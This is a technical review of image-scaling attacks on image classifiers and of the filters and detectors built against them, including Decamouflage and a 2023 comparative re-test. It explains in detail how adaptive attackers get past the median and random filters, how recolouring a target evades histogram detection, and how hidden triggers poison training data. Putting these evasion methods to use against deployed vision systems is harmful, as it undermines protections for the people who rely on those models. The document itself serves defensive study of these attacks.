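| TensorFlow nearest-neighbour | 99.6% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
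| TensorFlow bilinear | 100% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| TensorFlow bicubic | 100% | 99.4% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Pillow nearest-neighbour | 100% | 99.6% | 88.1% | 90.4% |

The median filter barely reduces accuracy, changing the system's prediction for about one harmless image in a hundred. The random filter with nearest-neighbour scaling changes the prediction for about one in ten. Because it runs on every image, it reduces accuracy even if no one ever attacks the system.

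The random filter works best with bilinear scaling, for both attack images and harmless ones, probably because of averaging. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies each randomly picked pixel straight into the output, while bilinear scaling usually blends up to four, so their errors partly cancel. Bicubic scaling reads more pixels, but it puts most of the weight on a few of them and gives some a negative weight, which would explain why its results fall in between. On these figures, the random filter suits a system that uses bilinear scaling and has little time per image. It is hard to recommend with nearest-neighbour scaling unless speed matters more than losing a tenth of the predictions.

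### The adaptive attack on the median filter

An attacker who knows about the median filter can try to control the median of each window. If the median equals the planted value, the filter leaves that value unchanged, and the target image still appears after scaling.

Quiring and colleagues' attack moves the window's median to p, the value the attacker wants. If the median is below p, the attacker raises the highest pixel value below p to p, then the next highest, and continues until the median reaches p. If the median is above p, the attacker instead lowers pixel values to p, starting with the lowest value above it.

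Take a window with nine usable pixels, which in order of brightness are

90, 95, 100, 105, **110**, 115, 120, 180, 200

The median is 110, and the attacker wants 160. The attacker raises 120, then 115, then 110 to 160, which gives

90, 95, 100, 105, **160**, 160, 160, 180, 200

Changing three pixels, by 40, 45 and 50 levels, was enough. The two brightest pixels already helped the attacker because they were above the wanted value.

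No cheaper attack on a single window exists. For the median of nine values to be 160, at least five of them must be 160 or more. Two already are, so three others have to rise. Any three would do, but the three nearest to 160 have the shortest way to go. In general, for an odd number k of pixels, of which l lie below p, the attacker has to change

L₀ = l − (k + 1)/2 + 1

pixels. In the example this is 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The appendix to the 2020 paper proves that the strategy minimises the number of changed pixels, the sum of the changes and the sum of their squares, all at once.

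The proof assumes that the median must equal p exactly and that the windows do not overlap. An attacker who accepts a slightly wrong colour does not have to change as much, and the real filter's windows overlap by design.

### What overlapping windows leave unproved

When windows overlap, a pixel that the attacker changes for one median also counts towards the medians of neighbouring windows. This hinders the attacker if one window has to become brighter and the next one darker, but helps if both have to change in the same direction, as they do where the target has a smooth area such as sky or a wall. The attack in the study works out its changes one window at a time, and nobody has shown that this gives the fewest changes for a whole image. An attacker who solved for all the windows together might need fewer.

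For nearest-neighbour scaling, there is a simple limit on how much the attacker can save by using the overlap between windows. Away from the borders, every pixel lies in exactly four windows, so changing one pixel can help in at most four of them. The attacker must therefore make at least a quarter of the changes that would be needed if the windows shared no pixels. The same bound holds for the sum of the squared changes.

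In the grey example, each window must contain 31 black pixels, so each 4×4 block must contain at least 31/4 = 7.75 on average, just over half of its 15 unsampled pixels. Blackening that many gives an attack image with a PSNR of about 5 dB, compared with 14.2 dB without the filter. The attacker can make slightly fewer changes by leaving the sampled pixels alone, because the filter discards them.

On flat areas, the median filter is slightly weaker than area scaling against attacks with a milder target, although it cleans up the standard attack more thoroughly. To change a grey of 200 to 150, the attacker only has to darken about half of the pixels by 50 levels, which gives a PSNR of about 17 dB. Against area scaling, the same change gives only 14.2 dB.

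In textured areas, the attacker can need to change even fewer pixels. If four in ten pixels of a window are already at least as bright as the attacker wants, only about another tenth must be brightened. The amount of change an attack needs therefore depends on the particular pair of source and target, and Quiring and colleagues conclude in their appendix that they cannot derive a general bound for this reason. They do show that the squared changes in a window add up to no more than L₀·(m − p)², but this is an upper bound on the change the best attack needs. A defender would need a lower bound, and the upper bound falls quickly as the target value approaches the median.

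### The adaptive attack on the random filter

The random filter picks a pixel from each window at random instead of taking the median, so an attacker can only raise the probability that it picks the wanted value. The adaptive attack sets a share δ of the pixels in each window to that value, choosing those already closest to it. The filter then picks the wanted value with a probability of at least δ. Changing fewer pixels would lower that probability.

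The two filters fail in different ways as δ grows. In a flat area, the median filter returns the source's value until about half of the window has changed, and then it returns the target's value. The random filter's output changes gradually. At δ = 50%, about half of the scaled pixels come from the target and half from the source, so the model receives a speckled mixture of the two pictures.

Quiring and colleagues also argue that an attacker could not guess the filter's choices. For a ratio of 5 and an output of 200×200 pixels, they count |P|·4βₕβᵥ, or four million, possible combinations. That figure is far too low because it adds up the candidates for each pixel instead of multiplying them. The filter chooses separately for each of the 40,000 sampled pixels, from up to 100 candidates, so the number of possible results has tens of thousands of digits.

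Submitting the same image repeatedly does not help the attacker much either. The random filter makes tens of thousands of separate picks each time, so the share of target pixels in the scaled image stays within a fraction of a percentage point of its expected value.

All of this assumes that the attacker cannot predict the random numbers. A developer might well fix the random seed to make testing easier, so that the same image always gives the same prediction. An attacker who knew the seed could compute which neighbour the filter will copy for each sampled pixel and set that neighbour to the target's value. The attack would then need no more changes than it does without a filter.

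### How much of the image the attacker has to rewrite

Quiring and colleagues tested the filters by gradually raising the maximum share of pixels that the adaptive attack could change in each window. The median filter resisted the attack until the attacker could change about 40% of each window. With the random filter, the attacker had to change an even larger share before the model reliably predicted the target's class.

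The 40% threshold is slightly below the half expected for a flat grey image, partly because real windows contain a range of values, some of which are already at or beyond the value the attacker wants. An attack also passes the test if the target's class is merely among the model's top predictions, and a rough version of the target can be enough for that.

The 40% limit is also not sharp. Some attack images reached the target's class when the attack could change only 20% of each window. The paper prints several of them, and in each one the full-size picture is an obvious mixture of source and target. Changing a fifth of the pixels therefore already makes the attack visible, though for most images it is not enough to reach the target's class.

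A user study with the median filter and OpenCV's three algorithms supported this. Participants spotted the hidden class in the vast majority of the adaptive attack images. In a few cases they recognised only the source's class, which the study defined as a success for the attacker. Quiring and colleagues attributed these cases to distortion so strong that people struggled to make out particular objects. A reviewer would probably reject such an image as damaged, but the study asked participants what they saw, not whether they would accept the image. The study covered only the median filter, so the evidence on visibility for the random filter comes from looking at the images and from the number of changed pixels.

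### "All possible attack variants"

The abstract of the 2020 paper says that the defence "prevents all possible attack variants". In 2023, Quiring and colleagues called the prevention defences "provably effective" and based a detector on both filters. The 2020 paper proves only which attack on a single median changes the image least, not how visible that attack must be. The stronger claim holds only under further conditions.

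The filter must target exactly the pixels that the program will read. If it is built for the old TensorFlow formula but the program uses Pillow, which reads different rows and columns, an attacker can plant the dots where Pillow reads. The filter then misses them, and the attack works in full. Defenders can avoid this because they control the program, but they have to update the filter whenever the program's scaling changes. A library update that moves the kernel by half a pixel, as TensorFlow's did, would disable the filter without any error message.

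The same condition applies to the output size. A service that passes each upload to several models has to make a separately filtered copy for every input size. In Lohn's file with two hidden pictures, for example, a filter set for one size cleans only the pixels sampled at that size and leaves most of the other hidden picture in place.

Keeping the filter secret adds little protection. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker can identify it with the same kind of test images that reveal the scaling algorithm, because a filter has only a few settings to try.

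The defence also depends on the target differing strongly from the source. Quiring and colleagues tested only pairs of realistic photographs, where the median and the wanted value are usually far apart, and found that the necessary changes were very large. An attacker who blends the target into the source at 30% opacity, as in clean-label poisoning, has to shift each pixel only 30% as far. On a flat area this adds about 10.5 dB to the PSNR, which raises the black target in the grey example from about 5 dB to nearly 16 dB. Gao and colleagues later used an even smaller difference, an adversarial perturbation, and got it past the median filter but not the random one.

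Local modifications, such as hidden backdoor triggers, raise a similar problem if the attacker can choose where they go. The filters treat each window separately, so they should repair a trigger's pixels just as they repair a whole picture. An adaptive attacker who wants a black box in a bright sky has to darken about half of that patch of sky, which is easy to see. But on a dark tyre or a shadow, the median is already nearly black, and a few small changes would be enough. The 2020 tests did not include triggers, and a trigger might also work less well on a dark background, so it is unclear how serious this weakness is.

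### Filtering raw sensor data

A scaling attack can start in a camera's raw data, before the camera has produced a picture. The sensor records this data as a single brightness value at each point, and a chain of processing steps in the camera turns the values into a colour picture. In *Adversarial RAW*, Li and Chen (2022) altered the raw data so that this processing produces an attack image, which turns into the target when a program scales it. Raw data is not meant for people to look at, so they are less likely to notice changes there.

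The attack tries to match the target while staying close to the source, and a factor c sets the weight of the first goal relative to the second. If the attacker can compute how each processing step responds to a small change, standard optimisation finds the answer directly. For a camera whose processing is secret or too complicated for this, Li and Chen fed raw data into the camera, collected the output pictures, and trained a neural network to reproduce the processing. They then computed the attack on the network and used it on the camera.

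With c = 2.5, the attack reached the target's class every time on two simple processing chains and, through the imitation, on OpenISP, an open-source chain. It also succeeded in every trial against VGG19, ResNet, Inception V3 and Baidu's animal classifier, assuming OpenISP had processed the pictures. Li and Chen set a limit of 0.025 for the average squared change. In the raw data, two of their five targets went slightly over it with bicubic scaling, while all five stayed below it with nearest-neighbour scaling.

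Li and Chen then tried two filters on the altered raw data, one that replaces a point with the average of its window and one that uses the median. Both cut the attack's success rate to zero, but Li and Chen concluded that such filters are "not necessarily reliable". The model no longer classified some of the filtered images as the target, but it did not assign them the source's class either. They attribute this to windows that contain both clean and altered points. The altered points affect the new value, and clean points lose detail that the model needs. They would prefer a defence that finds the altered points precisely and leaves all the others unchanged.

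That nearly describes the selective median filter, which overwrites only sampled pixels and leaves the other sampled pixels out of its calculation. So the result does not contradict the recovery rates of at least 99.6% in the 2020 test. The two tests are hard to compare because Li and Chen do not report how many images stayed misclassified. They also did not test an attacker who adapts to the filters.

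Raw data is also harder to filter. The camera computes each colour pixel from several neighbouring sensor points, so each sampled pixel depends on several raw values, and the filter would have to find and replace all of them. In most cameras, neighbouring points also record different colours, so a plain median over a window mixes red, green and blue readings. A defender can avoid both difficulties by filtering the finished picture just before scaling, because an attack that began in the raw data relies on the same sampled pixels as any other. Li and Chen applied their filters only to the raw data, so the recovery rate for filtering the finished picture is unknown.

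## Detection from colour statistics and how it was evaded

Median and random filters repair an image without revealing that anyone attacked it. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues suggested two detectors for owners who want to know about an attack.

Both detectors shrink the suspect image A with the algorithm that the model's program uses, then enlarge the result to the original size to get A′. A harmless photograph becomes blurred but otherwise changes little, but an attack image turns into the target, because shrinking reveals the target and enlarging preserves it. The detectors then convert A and A′ to greyscale, describe each with 256 numbers, one per brightness value, and compare the two sets.

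### The two statistics

The intensity histogram counts pixels:

h(v) = number of pixels with the value v

Colour scattering measures where those pixels lie:

c(v) = average distance from the image centre of all pixels with the value v

Either way, the defender has a list x for A and a list y for A′, and computes their cosine similarity:

s = Σ x(v)·y(v) / (√Σ x(v)² · √Σ y(v)²)

No entry is negative, so s lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. An image counts as an attack if s is below a chosen threshold.

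In the grey example, where nearest-neighbour scaling at β = 4 turns light grey into black, the histograms have only two occupied values:

| | Pixels at 0 | Pixels at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack image A | 50,176 | 752,640 |
| Round-trip copy A′ | 802,816 | 0 |

The similarity is 50,176 / √(50,176² + 752,640²), or 1/√226, which is about 0.07. A plain grey image without the dots would score exactly 1.

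Colour scattering gives a much weaker signal for the same image. The dots and the grey pixels are both spread evenly over the whole picture, so each group lies about 343 pixels from the centre on average. The list for A therefore has the entry 343 at pixel values 0 and 200, while the list for A′ has it only at 0. If an absent value counts as zero, the similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The statistic ignores how many pixels share a value, so the 50,176 dots count as much as the 752,640 grey pixels.

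In real photographs the signal is probably even weaker. Most photographs contain nearly all 256 values, and the pixels of any one value tend to be spread around the picture, so the average distances are similar. If the entries for two unrelated photographs vary independently by about 10% around the same average, their similarity is 0.99, and the threshold has to separate scores that are all close to 1.

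Xiao and colleagues tested the detectors on 935 photographs, hiding a wolf, a human face and a cat in each. In their wolf-in-sheep example, the histogram similarity was 0.50 for the attack image and 0.96 for the unaltered one. Across the test set, unaltered images scored higher than attack images on both statistics, and they concluded that the detectors work well in most cases. But their attacker did not adapt to the detectors, and every attack made changes across the whole image.

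### Small triggers in a whole-image count

An attacker who poisons training data doesn't have to replace the whole scaled image. Quiring and Rieck therefore tested both detectors on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes. A scaling attack needs a larger source image, so they enlarged the photographs to 256×256, which gives a scaling ratio of 8. They used TensorFlow 1.13's bilinear scaling, which reads one pixel in 64 at this ratio.

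This set-up probably favours the detectors. A photograph enlarged from 32×32 pixels has almost no fine detail to lose, so harmless images should barely change when scaled down and back up, and an attack should stand out more than it would among real high-resolution photographs.

For the backdoor, Quiring and Rieck followed BadNets, a well-known poisoning method. They used a black square in the lower-left corner as the trigger and repeated the experiment with each of the ten classes as the target. With 5% of the training data altered, the backdoor worked almost every time, and the model's accuracy on clean images barely changed. The backdoor worked just as well when a scaling attack hid the square, whether only in the images submitted later or in the training images too. A close look at the corner still shows some unusual noise, because the black pixels contrast sharply with their neighbours,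 but a quick check would easily miss it.

Neither detector reliably found these images. Quiring and Rieck measured this with ROC curves, which plot the share of attacks caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold varies, so the result doesn't depend on a single threshold. They attribute the failure to the trigger being too small for the round trip to make A′ differ much from A.

The grey example shows how small the difference is. Suppose the attacker wants the 225-pixel black box that Quiring and colleagues used in 2023. At β = 4, the attacker blackens 225 pixels of the large image, and the box covers 3,600 pixels of A′. The histogram similarity is 0.99999.

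A uniform grey image is an extreme case, because one entry dominates its histogram. If the source has equal numbers of pixels at all 256 values, the box changes the histogram more, but the similarity is still about 0.998. The unaltered sheep photograph scored 0.96, because ordinary blurring changes the histogram of a whole photograph more than the trigger does. A threshold strict enough to catch the box would therefore flag that photograph too.

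Colour scattering does no better, even though a trigger should affect it most in the corner. A box in the corner lies about 590 pixels from the centre, compared with an average of 343. If every entry starts at 343 and the box raises the one for black to 590, the similarity drops only to 0.999, because the other 255 entries are unchanged.

### Faint changes across the whole picture

The detectors did better against clean-label poisoning, where the attacker blends a faint image Z into correctly labelled pictures of another class. Quiring and Rieck tested 50 randomly chosen pairs of classes, with Z at 30% opacity. The more poisoned images they added, the more often the model classified Z as the attacker intended. Hiding the blend with a scaling attack made the poisoning only slightly less successful.

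At a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, the histogram detected 94.5% of the poisoned images and colour scattering detected 48.2%. In 2023, Quiring and colleagues also found the histogram more accurate on ImageNet photographs with global modifications, at 98.85% against 55.88% for colour scattering. On local modifications, both methods were about 50% accurate.

The histogram responds strongly even to a blend at 30% opacity because cosine similarity treats brightness values as separate categories. Blending black into a grey of 200 at 30% gives a grey of 140. In the grey example, a target of 140 scores the same 0.07 as pure black, and so would a target of 199, because the score depends on whether the pixels have changed from 200, not on how much. This makes the histogram sensitive to faint changes over a large area, at least where the source has flat areas of colour, but harmless smoothing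 also lowers the score.

An attacker faces a trade-off between evading human and automated checks. Quiring and Rieck found that people could not make out the hidden blend even on close inspection, because it appears as weak noise across the whole image, whereas the trigger left a patch of visible noise. The histogram detector is better at catching the blend than the trigger, so it would complement a human reviewer if the attacker did not know about it.

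### Concealed triggers on traffic signs

Reif, Stolz and colleagues later combined the small trigger with the unchanged label in *The Image Scaling Attack*, where they poisoned a classifier for German traffic signs. They enlarged the signs to 800×800 pixels, then shrank them to 64×64 with Pillow's nearest-neighbour filter. At this ratio of 12.5, the filter reads about one pixel in 156.

One attack hid a small yellow shape in training images and relabelled them as 100 km/h speed limit signs. The shape's size, shade and position varied at random so that the model would also respond to a real yellow sticker seen from different angles and in different light. Another attack changed no labels but made the images of two classes turn into each other when scaled, so the model learned each sign under the other's label. A third hid a green rectangle in some images of the target class only, as a trigger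 that the attacker could later add to any other sign.

Reif and colleagues report success rates above 90% for the stronger attacks, and they activated a hidden trigger with a physical object at test time. A reviewer comparing pictures with labels would find nothing wrong with the green-rectangle images, and by the arithmetic above, a whole-image histogram would probably not flag them either. But the attacks as tested depend on Pillow's nearest-neighbour filter, so any of the library's other filters would stop them.

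### Matching the histogram

The histogram performed well against clean-label poisoning when the attacker did not know about the defence. Quiring and Rieck then designed an adaptive attack that prepares the target image differently but leaves the scaling attack unchanged.

The attacker recolours the target with histogram matching, a standard image-editing operation, so that its histogram resembles the source's. The darkest tenth of the target's pixels take the values of the darkest tenth of the source's, and so on up to the brightest. The order from dark to light stays the same, so the target usually remains recognisable. When the defender scales the attack image down and back up, the result is a different picture with roughly the same number of pixels at each brightness.

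The match is never exact, and it works best when the two images already have similar tones. Quiring and Rieck therefore let the attacker prepare more images than needed and keep those with the highest similarity scores. This is realistic in clean-label poisoning, where the attacker can use any picture from the target class as a source.

The adaptive attack significantly lowered the detection rate of both statistics, including colour scattering, which it was not designed to evade. Quiring and Rieck show the drop as ROC curves, not as a single figure, and conclude that neither detector reliably finds clean-label attacks any more. The poisoning remained almost as effective as before. Quiring and Rieck attribute the small loss to the recolouring, which embeds parts of Z more weakly, especially in very dark or highly saturated images.

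Histogram matching restricts the attacker because the target can use only the brightness values in the source, in about the same amounts. In the grey example, every pixel of the source is 200, so every pixel of a matched target would also be 200 and the hidden picture would disappear. A dark photograph with a narrow range of tones causes the same problem to a lesser degree. The restriction mattered little in the experiment, partly because a clean-label target is already 70% source. Nobody has reported the same attack with an unrelated target, such as a wolf recoloured to match a sheep, so its effectiveness there is less certain.

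### What the statistics leave out

A histogram records how many pixels have each value, but not where they are. A 4×4 image with eight black and eight white pixels shares its histogram with 12,869 others. An attacker who has to match the histogram can choose any of these, and a full-size photograph gives far more options.

Colour scattering records position only as the average distance from the centre. Mirroring a picture or turning it upside down changes neither these distances nor the colour counts. An attack image that shows a "turn left" sign and scales to the mirrored "turn right" sign would therefore score nearly the same as a harmless image on both statistics, without any recolouring.

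Converting the images to greyscale also discards colour. With the usual conversion formula, pure red at full strength and green at about half strength both become a grey of 76. An attacker could swap one for the other without affecting either statistic, although neither the 2019 nor the 2020 paper tested this.

Quiring and colleagues later argued more generally that measures which aggregate an image lose information, and that an adaptive attacker can exploit this loss. They preferred to compare A with A′ by PSNR. PSNR also reduces two images to one number, but that number is high only if pixels in the same positions match, so it would reveal the mirrored sign and the recoloured target. Like the histogram, though, it changes little when the attack adds only a small trigger.

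The histogram detector thus relies on the attacker changing most of the scaled image and not adjusting the target's tones to match the source's. Colour scattering relies on the attack also shifting many brightness values towards or away from the centre, which an attacker may avoid unintentionally. Both rely on the attack being designed for the scaling algorithm and output size that the defender uses for the round trip, since otherwise the target does not appear in the defender's copy.

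## Decamouflage: three detectors and an independent re-test

An attacker can imitate the colour statistics of a source image because those statistics contain little information about pixel positions. *Decamouflage* (Kim et al., preprint 2020, published 2021) instead uses three detectors. The first compares the image with a copy that has been scaled down and back up, the second compares it with a minimum-filtered copy, and the third counts peaks in the image's frequency spectrum.

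Kim and colleagues chose detection over prevention because it leaves the image and the scaling function unchanged. They worried that robust scaling algorithms might be incompatible with existing systems, and that repairing pixels would lower the quality of the images a model receives. The detectors can check a collection of images before training, or each image as it arrives.

### Scaling down and up again

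The down-and-up comparison uses the same round trip as the detectors Xiao and colleagues suggested in 2019. It compares the suspect image A directly with its round-trip copy A′, using SSIM or the mean squared error (MSE) instead of colour statistics.

In the grey example at β = 4, A′ is completely black. One in 16 pixels of A was already black and the other 15 differ by 200, so the MSE is 15/16 · 200², or 37,500. Plain grey without the dots has an MSE of 0. Real photographs fall in between because the round trip removes fine detail. Kim and colleagues measured an average MSE of 219 across 1,000 harmless images, or a typical difference of about 15 levels per pixel.

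The threshold for this detector was an MSE of 1,715. Hiding a grey of 150 instead of black gives an MSE of 2,344, which is still flagged, but a grey of 160 gives 1,500 and goes undetected. The histogram detector would give both greys the same low score as black, so this detector is less sensitive to faint changes.

### The minimum filter

The next detector applies a minimum filter, which can reveal a hidden picture by keeping only the darkest value in each window (2×2 pixels in the illustration in *Decamouflage*). It then compares the filtered copy with the original, again by MSE or SSIM.

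In the grey example, each black dot grows to four pixels, so three pixels in every 16 change from 200 to 0. The resulting MSE is 7,500, above the threshold of 5,683 that Kim and colleagues used for the filter.

The result depends on the target being darker than the source. If the attacker hides a near-white target (pixel value 250) in a dark grey source (50), the filter deletes the bright dots instead of enlarging them. Only one pixel in 16 changes, the MSE is 2,500, and the image passes. A larger source image also helps the attacker, because the dots are further apart while the window stays the same size. At β = 8, the black dots give an MSE of only 1,875.

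The filter also changes harmless photographs considerably because it darkens every edge and texture. Their average MSE was 1,952, about nine times their average in the down-and-up comparison, which leaves less room for a threshold between harmless images and attacks.

### Counting peaks in the frequency spectrum

Kim and colleagues liken the attack to steganography, the practice of hiding information in ordinary-looking files, and so they borrow a method from steganalysis, which tries to detect it. The method uses the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For a square image f with N×N pixels,

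F(k, l) = Σ f(x, y) · e^(−2πi(kx + ly)/N), summed over all pixels (x, y)

The magnitude of F(k, l) is the strength of the wave that repeats k times along one axis and l times along the other. The detector takes the logarithm of the magnitudes to make weak waves visible and moves the lowest frequencies to the middle. The resulting spectrum of a typical photograph has one bright spot at the centre, and pixels planted at regular intervals add more spots.

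The detector counts the spots by keeping only a disc around the centre, converting it to black and white, and running a standard algorithm that finds the outlines of separate shapes. Kim and colleagues call this count the number of centred spectrum points (CSP) and treat an image with more than one as an attack.

The grid of dots in the grey example produces one point at the centre and 15 others, each a fifteenth as strong. The nearest of the 15 are 224 steps from the centre. The detector counts them only if its disc reaches that far and its brightness cut-off is low enough.

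Unlike the down-and-up comparison, the minimum filter and the peak count do not require the defender to know the scaling algorithm or the output size. They could therefore flag an attack image in a public collection even if the attacker made it for a different system.

### Setting the thresholds

Kim and colleagues set thresholds in two ways, which they call white-box and black-box. Here the terms describe whether the defender has examples of the attack, although they usually describe what an attacker knows about a defence. The attacker is static in both cases.

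To set its white-box thresholds, Decamouflage took 1,000 source and 1,000 target images from the data set of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and made 1,000 attack images with the code from the 2019 study. It then scored every image, tried thresholds halfway between the score of a harmless image and that of an attack image, and kept the most accurate one. For SSIM, where lower scores indicate an attack, the threshold was 0.61 in the down-and-up comparison and 0.38 with the minimum filter.

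Decamouflage set its black-box thresholds using only harmless images, so that the most suspicious 1%, 2% or 3% of them would be wrongly flagged as attacks. It recommends 1%, which gave the best accuracy in three of four cases. The peak count doesn't need this step because its threshold is always two spots.

Decamouflage decides by majority vote among its three detectors. Kim and colleagues argue that the vote makes adaptive attacks harder because an attacker has to evade the detectors together, though evading two is enough.

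### The reported accuracy

To test the detectors on unfamiliar images, Kim and colleagues took 1,000 source and 1,000 target images from Caltech 256, a collection of photographs in 256 object categories. The preprint reports these results, with the 1% threshold in the columns without attack samples:

| Detector | Accuracy with attack samples | Missed attacks | False alarms | Accuracy without attack samples | Missed attacks | False alarms |
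|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-and-up, MSE | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Down-and-up, SSIM | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Minimum filter, MSE | 98.6% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 98.4% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Minimum filter, SSIM | 99.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 99.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Peak count (CSP) | 98.9% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Majority vote | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

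The abstract of the published version of *Decamouflage* gives an accuracy of 98.5% without attack samples, instead of 99.8%, and the same 99.9% with them.

On a desktop computer, the peak count took 3 milliseconds per image, each MSE comparison took 11, and the two SSIM comparisons took 137 and 174. All are fast enough to check images as they arrive, at least at moderate volumes.

Some of the figures in the preprint are hard to reconcile. The error rates for the peak count look swapped, because the preprint also states that this detector caught 98.2% of attack images, which would mean it missed 1.8%, not 0.3%. The thresholds set without attack samples raise a more serious doubt. With both comparison methods and both measures, thresholds of 1%, 2% and 3% produced false-alarm rates of exactly 1.0%, 2.0% and 3.0% in all twelve cases. Even in a fresh sample of 1,000 images from the same collection,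 a rate of 1% would typically vary by about 0.3 percentage points. Kim and colleagues probably measured these rates on the same images they used to set the thresholds. If so, the matches don't show how well the thresholds would work on another collection.

Kim and colleagues also sent attack images that the system had missed to the image-recognition services of Microsoft Azure, Baidu and Tencent. Most of these images did not produce the attacker's target, and they conclude that such attacks lose their purpose. But the services did not recognise the original picture in them either. Baidu, for example, labelled one original "killer whale" and its attack version "non-animal". That would be enough for an attacker who only wants the model to be wrong.

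The preprint describes no adaptive attack on any of the detectors. The abstract of the published version claims high robustness against adaptive attacks, such as varying the size of the attack image. Varying the size is a limited test, because an attacker who knows the detectors can also choose the target's brightness, its contrast with the source and the area it covers.

### The common test of 2023

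In 2023, Quiring and colleagues ran the same test on all the earlier detectors and on new ones that predict where the frequency peaks must lie or compare an image with its cleaned copy. They drew 1,000 random pairs of source and target images from ImageNet and varied the scaling ratio so that the results would not depend on a single ratio. The two images in a pair had to belong to different classes and receive different predictions from VGG19.

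They ran the attack against seven combinations of algorithm and library: nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour scaling in Pillow. They kept only attack images that looked like the source and turned into the target when scaled. The number of successes differed between combinations, so they used 585 from each, the most that all seven could supply. Another 585 ImageNet photographs served as harmless images.

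Quiring and colleagues used half of each set to fix the thresholds at 1% false alarms, and a separate part of that half to choose any further settings. For local modifications, they used the same 585 source images and hid a small black box in the lower left corner of each scaled image.

Since the test halves contain equal numbers of attack and harmless images, the share of attacks that a detector caught follows from its accuracy and its false-alarm rate. The table gives this share for global modifications, and accuracy for both kinds of attack, averaged over the seven combinations:

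| Detector | Global: accuracy | Global: attacks caught | Local: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down-and-up, histogram | 98.9% | 98% | 50.4% |
| Down-and-up, MSE | 98.5% | 98% | 49.7% |
| Maximum filter, SSIM | 87.0% | 76% | 49.9% |
| Minimum filter, SSIM | 85.2% | 72% | 49.8% |
| Down-and-up, SSIM | 76.2% | 54% | 49.5% |
| Minimum filter, MSE | 64.7% | 31% | 49.6% |
| Maximum filter, MSE | 60.6% | 23% | 49.6% |
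| Down-and-up, colour scattering | 55.9% | 13% | 51.6% |
| Peak count (CSP) | 50.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

Only the histogram and the MSE came close to the accuracy that their supporters or *Decamouflage* had claimed for a down-and-up comparison. The histogram did well even though Kim and colleagues had rejected it as an invalid measure. But its success holds only against a static attacker, since Quiring and Rieck had already evaded the histogram by recolouring the target.

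The other detectors from *Decamouflage* did much worse in the re-test than in their original tests. This may be partly because of how the two groups selected attack images. Quiring and colleagues discarded attacks with visible distortion, whereas Kim and colleagues describe no such selection. Visible attacks should also be easier for a detector to catch, because they change more pixels or change them more strongly.

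SSIM worked better than MSE with the minimum and maximum filters, but worse with down-and-up scaling, where its accuracy also varied widely between scaling algorithms. This is likely because scaling an image down and back up blurs the fine structure that SSIM measures, even when the image is harmless, while the filters mainly change brightness, which raises the MSE.

Detection was also more accurate with wider scaling kernels. In TensorFlow, the minimum filter with SSIM was 84.5% accurate for nearest-neighbour scaling, 85.7% for bilinear and 89.6% for bicubic. With a wider kernel, the attacker has to change more pixels, so the filter has more altered pixels to enlarge.

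### Natural peaks and a detector that stayed silent

Quiring and colleagues say the peak count fails because harmless images can also have several peaks. They show two examples from ImageNet that they say the original detector would flag. One contains a radiator grille, whose regular pattern produces bright spots much as planted pixels do. Brick walls, fences and woven cloth would presumably cause the same problem.

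Natural peaks would explain false alarms, but the table in the published paper lists no false alarms. The original peak count had a false-alarm rate of 0.00% and an accuracy of 50.00% in every combination, so it never raised an alarm.

It is unclear why the detector flagged nothing. Its disc and brightness cut-off determine which peaks it counts, and with settings that suited Kim and colleagues' images, it may have counted only the central spot in ImageNet photographs of many different sizes.

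The natural peaks fit better with the results of an adjusted version, in which Quiring and colleagues chose the permitted number of spots from the data. This version reached 76.7% accuracy and caught about 55% of attacks. Some harmless images have several peaks, so a defender who wants only 1% false alarms has to permit more than one spot, which lets through attack images with few visible peaks. Regular patterns in the scene would limit any detector that counts peaks without checking whether they are where an attack would produce them.

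### The disagreement over PSNR

Kim and colleagues recommended MSE but advised against PSNR. In their down-and-up comparison, MSE separated 1,000 harmless images from 1,000 attack images almost perfectly, while the PSNR scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. They suspected that large individual errors affect PSNR more than MSE.

The two findings can't both be right, because PSNR depends on the two images only through the MSE. Every MSE threshold therefore has a PSNR threshold that divides the images the same way. The MSE threshold of 1,715 corresponds to a PSNR of 15.8 dB. In the 2023 test, both measures had an accuracy of 98.54%.

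Quiring and colleagues suspect an integer overflow in the earlier code, though they do not identify the faulty line. Programs often store pixels as 8-bit numbers, which can hold only 0 to 255. If a program subtracts 101 from 100 in this format, the result wraps round to 255 instead of −1, so a tiny difference counts as a huge one. Whatever the cause, their result supports using MSE in the down-and-up comparison, and PSNR would work equally well.

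### Small triggers and faint targets

All the older detectors failed on local modifications, with accuracies between 49.5% and 51.6%. Most fell slightly below 50% because they raised a few false alarms and caught almost none of the attacks.

The grey example shows how little a trigger contributes to the MSE. The 225-pixel black box gives an MSE of 37,500 · 225/50,176, or about 168. An average harmless photograph in Kim and colleagues' data had an MSE of 219 from blurring alone. Any threshold high enough to accept ordinary photographs would miss the box, even though black on light grey is nearly the strongest possible contrast.

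To address this, Quiring and colleagues tried dividing the image into patches and using down-and-up scaling to compare each one separately, so that the trigger would fill most of a patch. They found that the scaling itself adds too much noise. Across a whole image, this noise is small compared with the change caused by a completely different target, but in a small patch it distorts the comparison.

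Most of the older detectors struggle with faint targets, even when the target covers the whole image. In the overlay test, the histogram reached 92.5%, but none of the others exceeded 60%, including the down-and-up comparison by MSE. At 30% opacity, the attack contributes only 9% as much to the MSE as it does at full opacity, while the blur from scaling down and back up stays the same.

### Why an adaptive attacker should find the comparison hard to evade

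Quiring and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack on the down-and-up comparison should not be possible. A scaling attack works because shrinking skips pixels, but enlarging skips none. Each pixel of the small image usually contributes to several pixels of the large one, so the attacker cannot hide a second picture in the small image that would disguise the target again when it is enlarged. They checked the code of OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow and found that the enlarging algorithms all behave this way.

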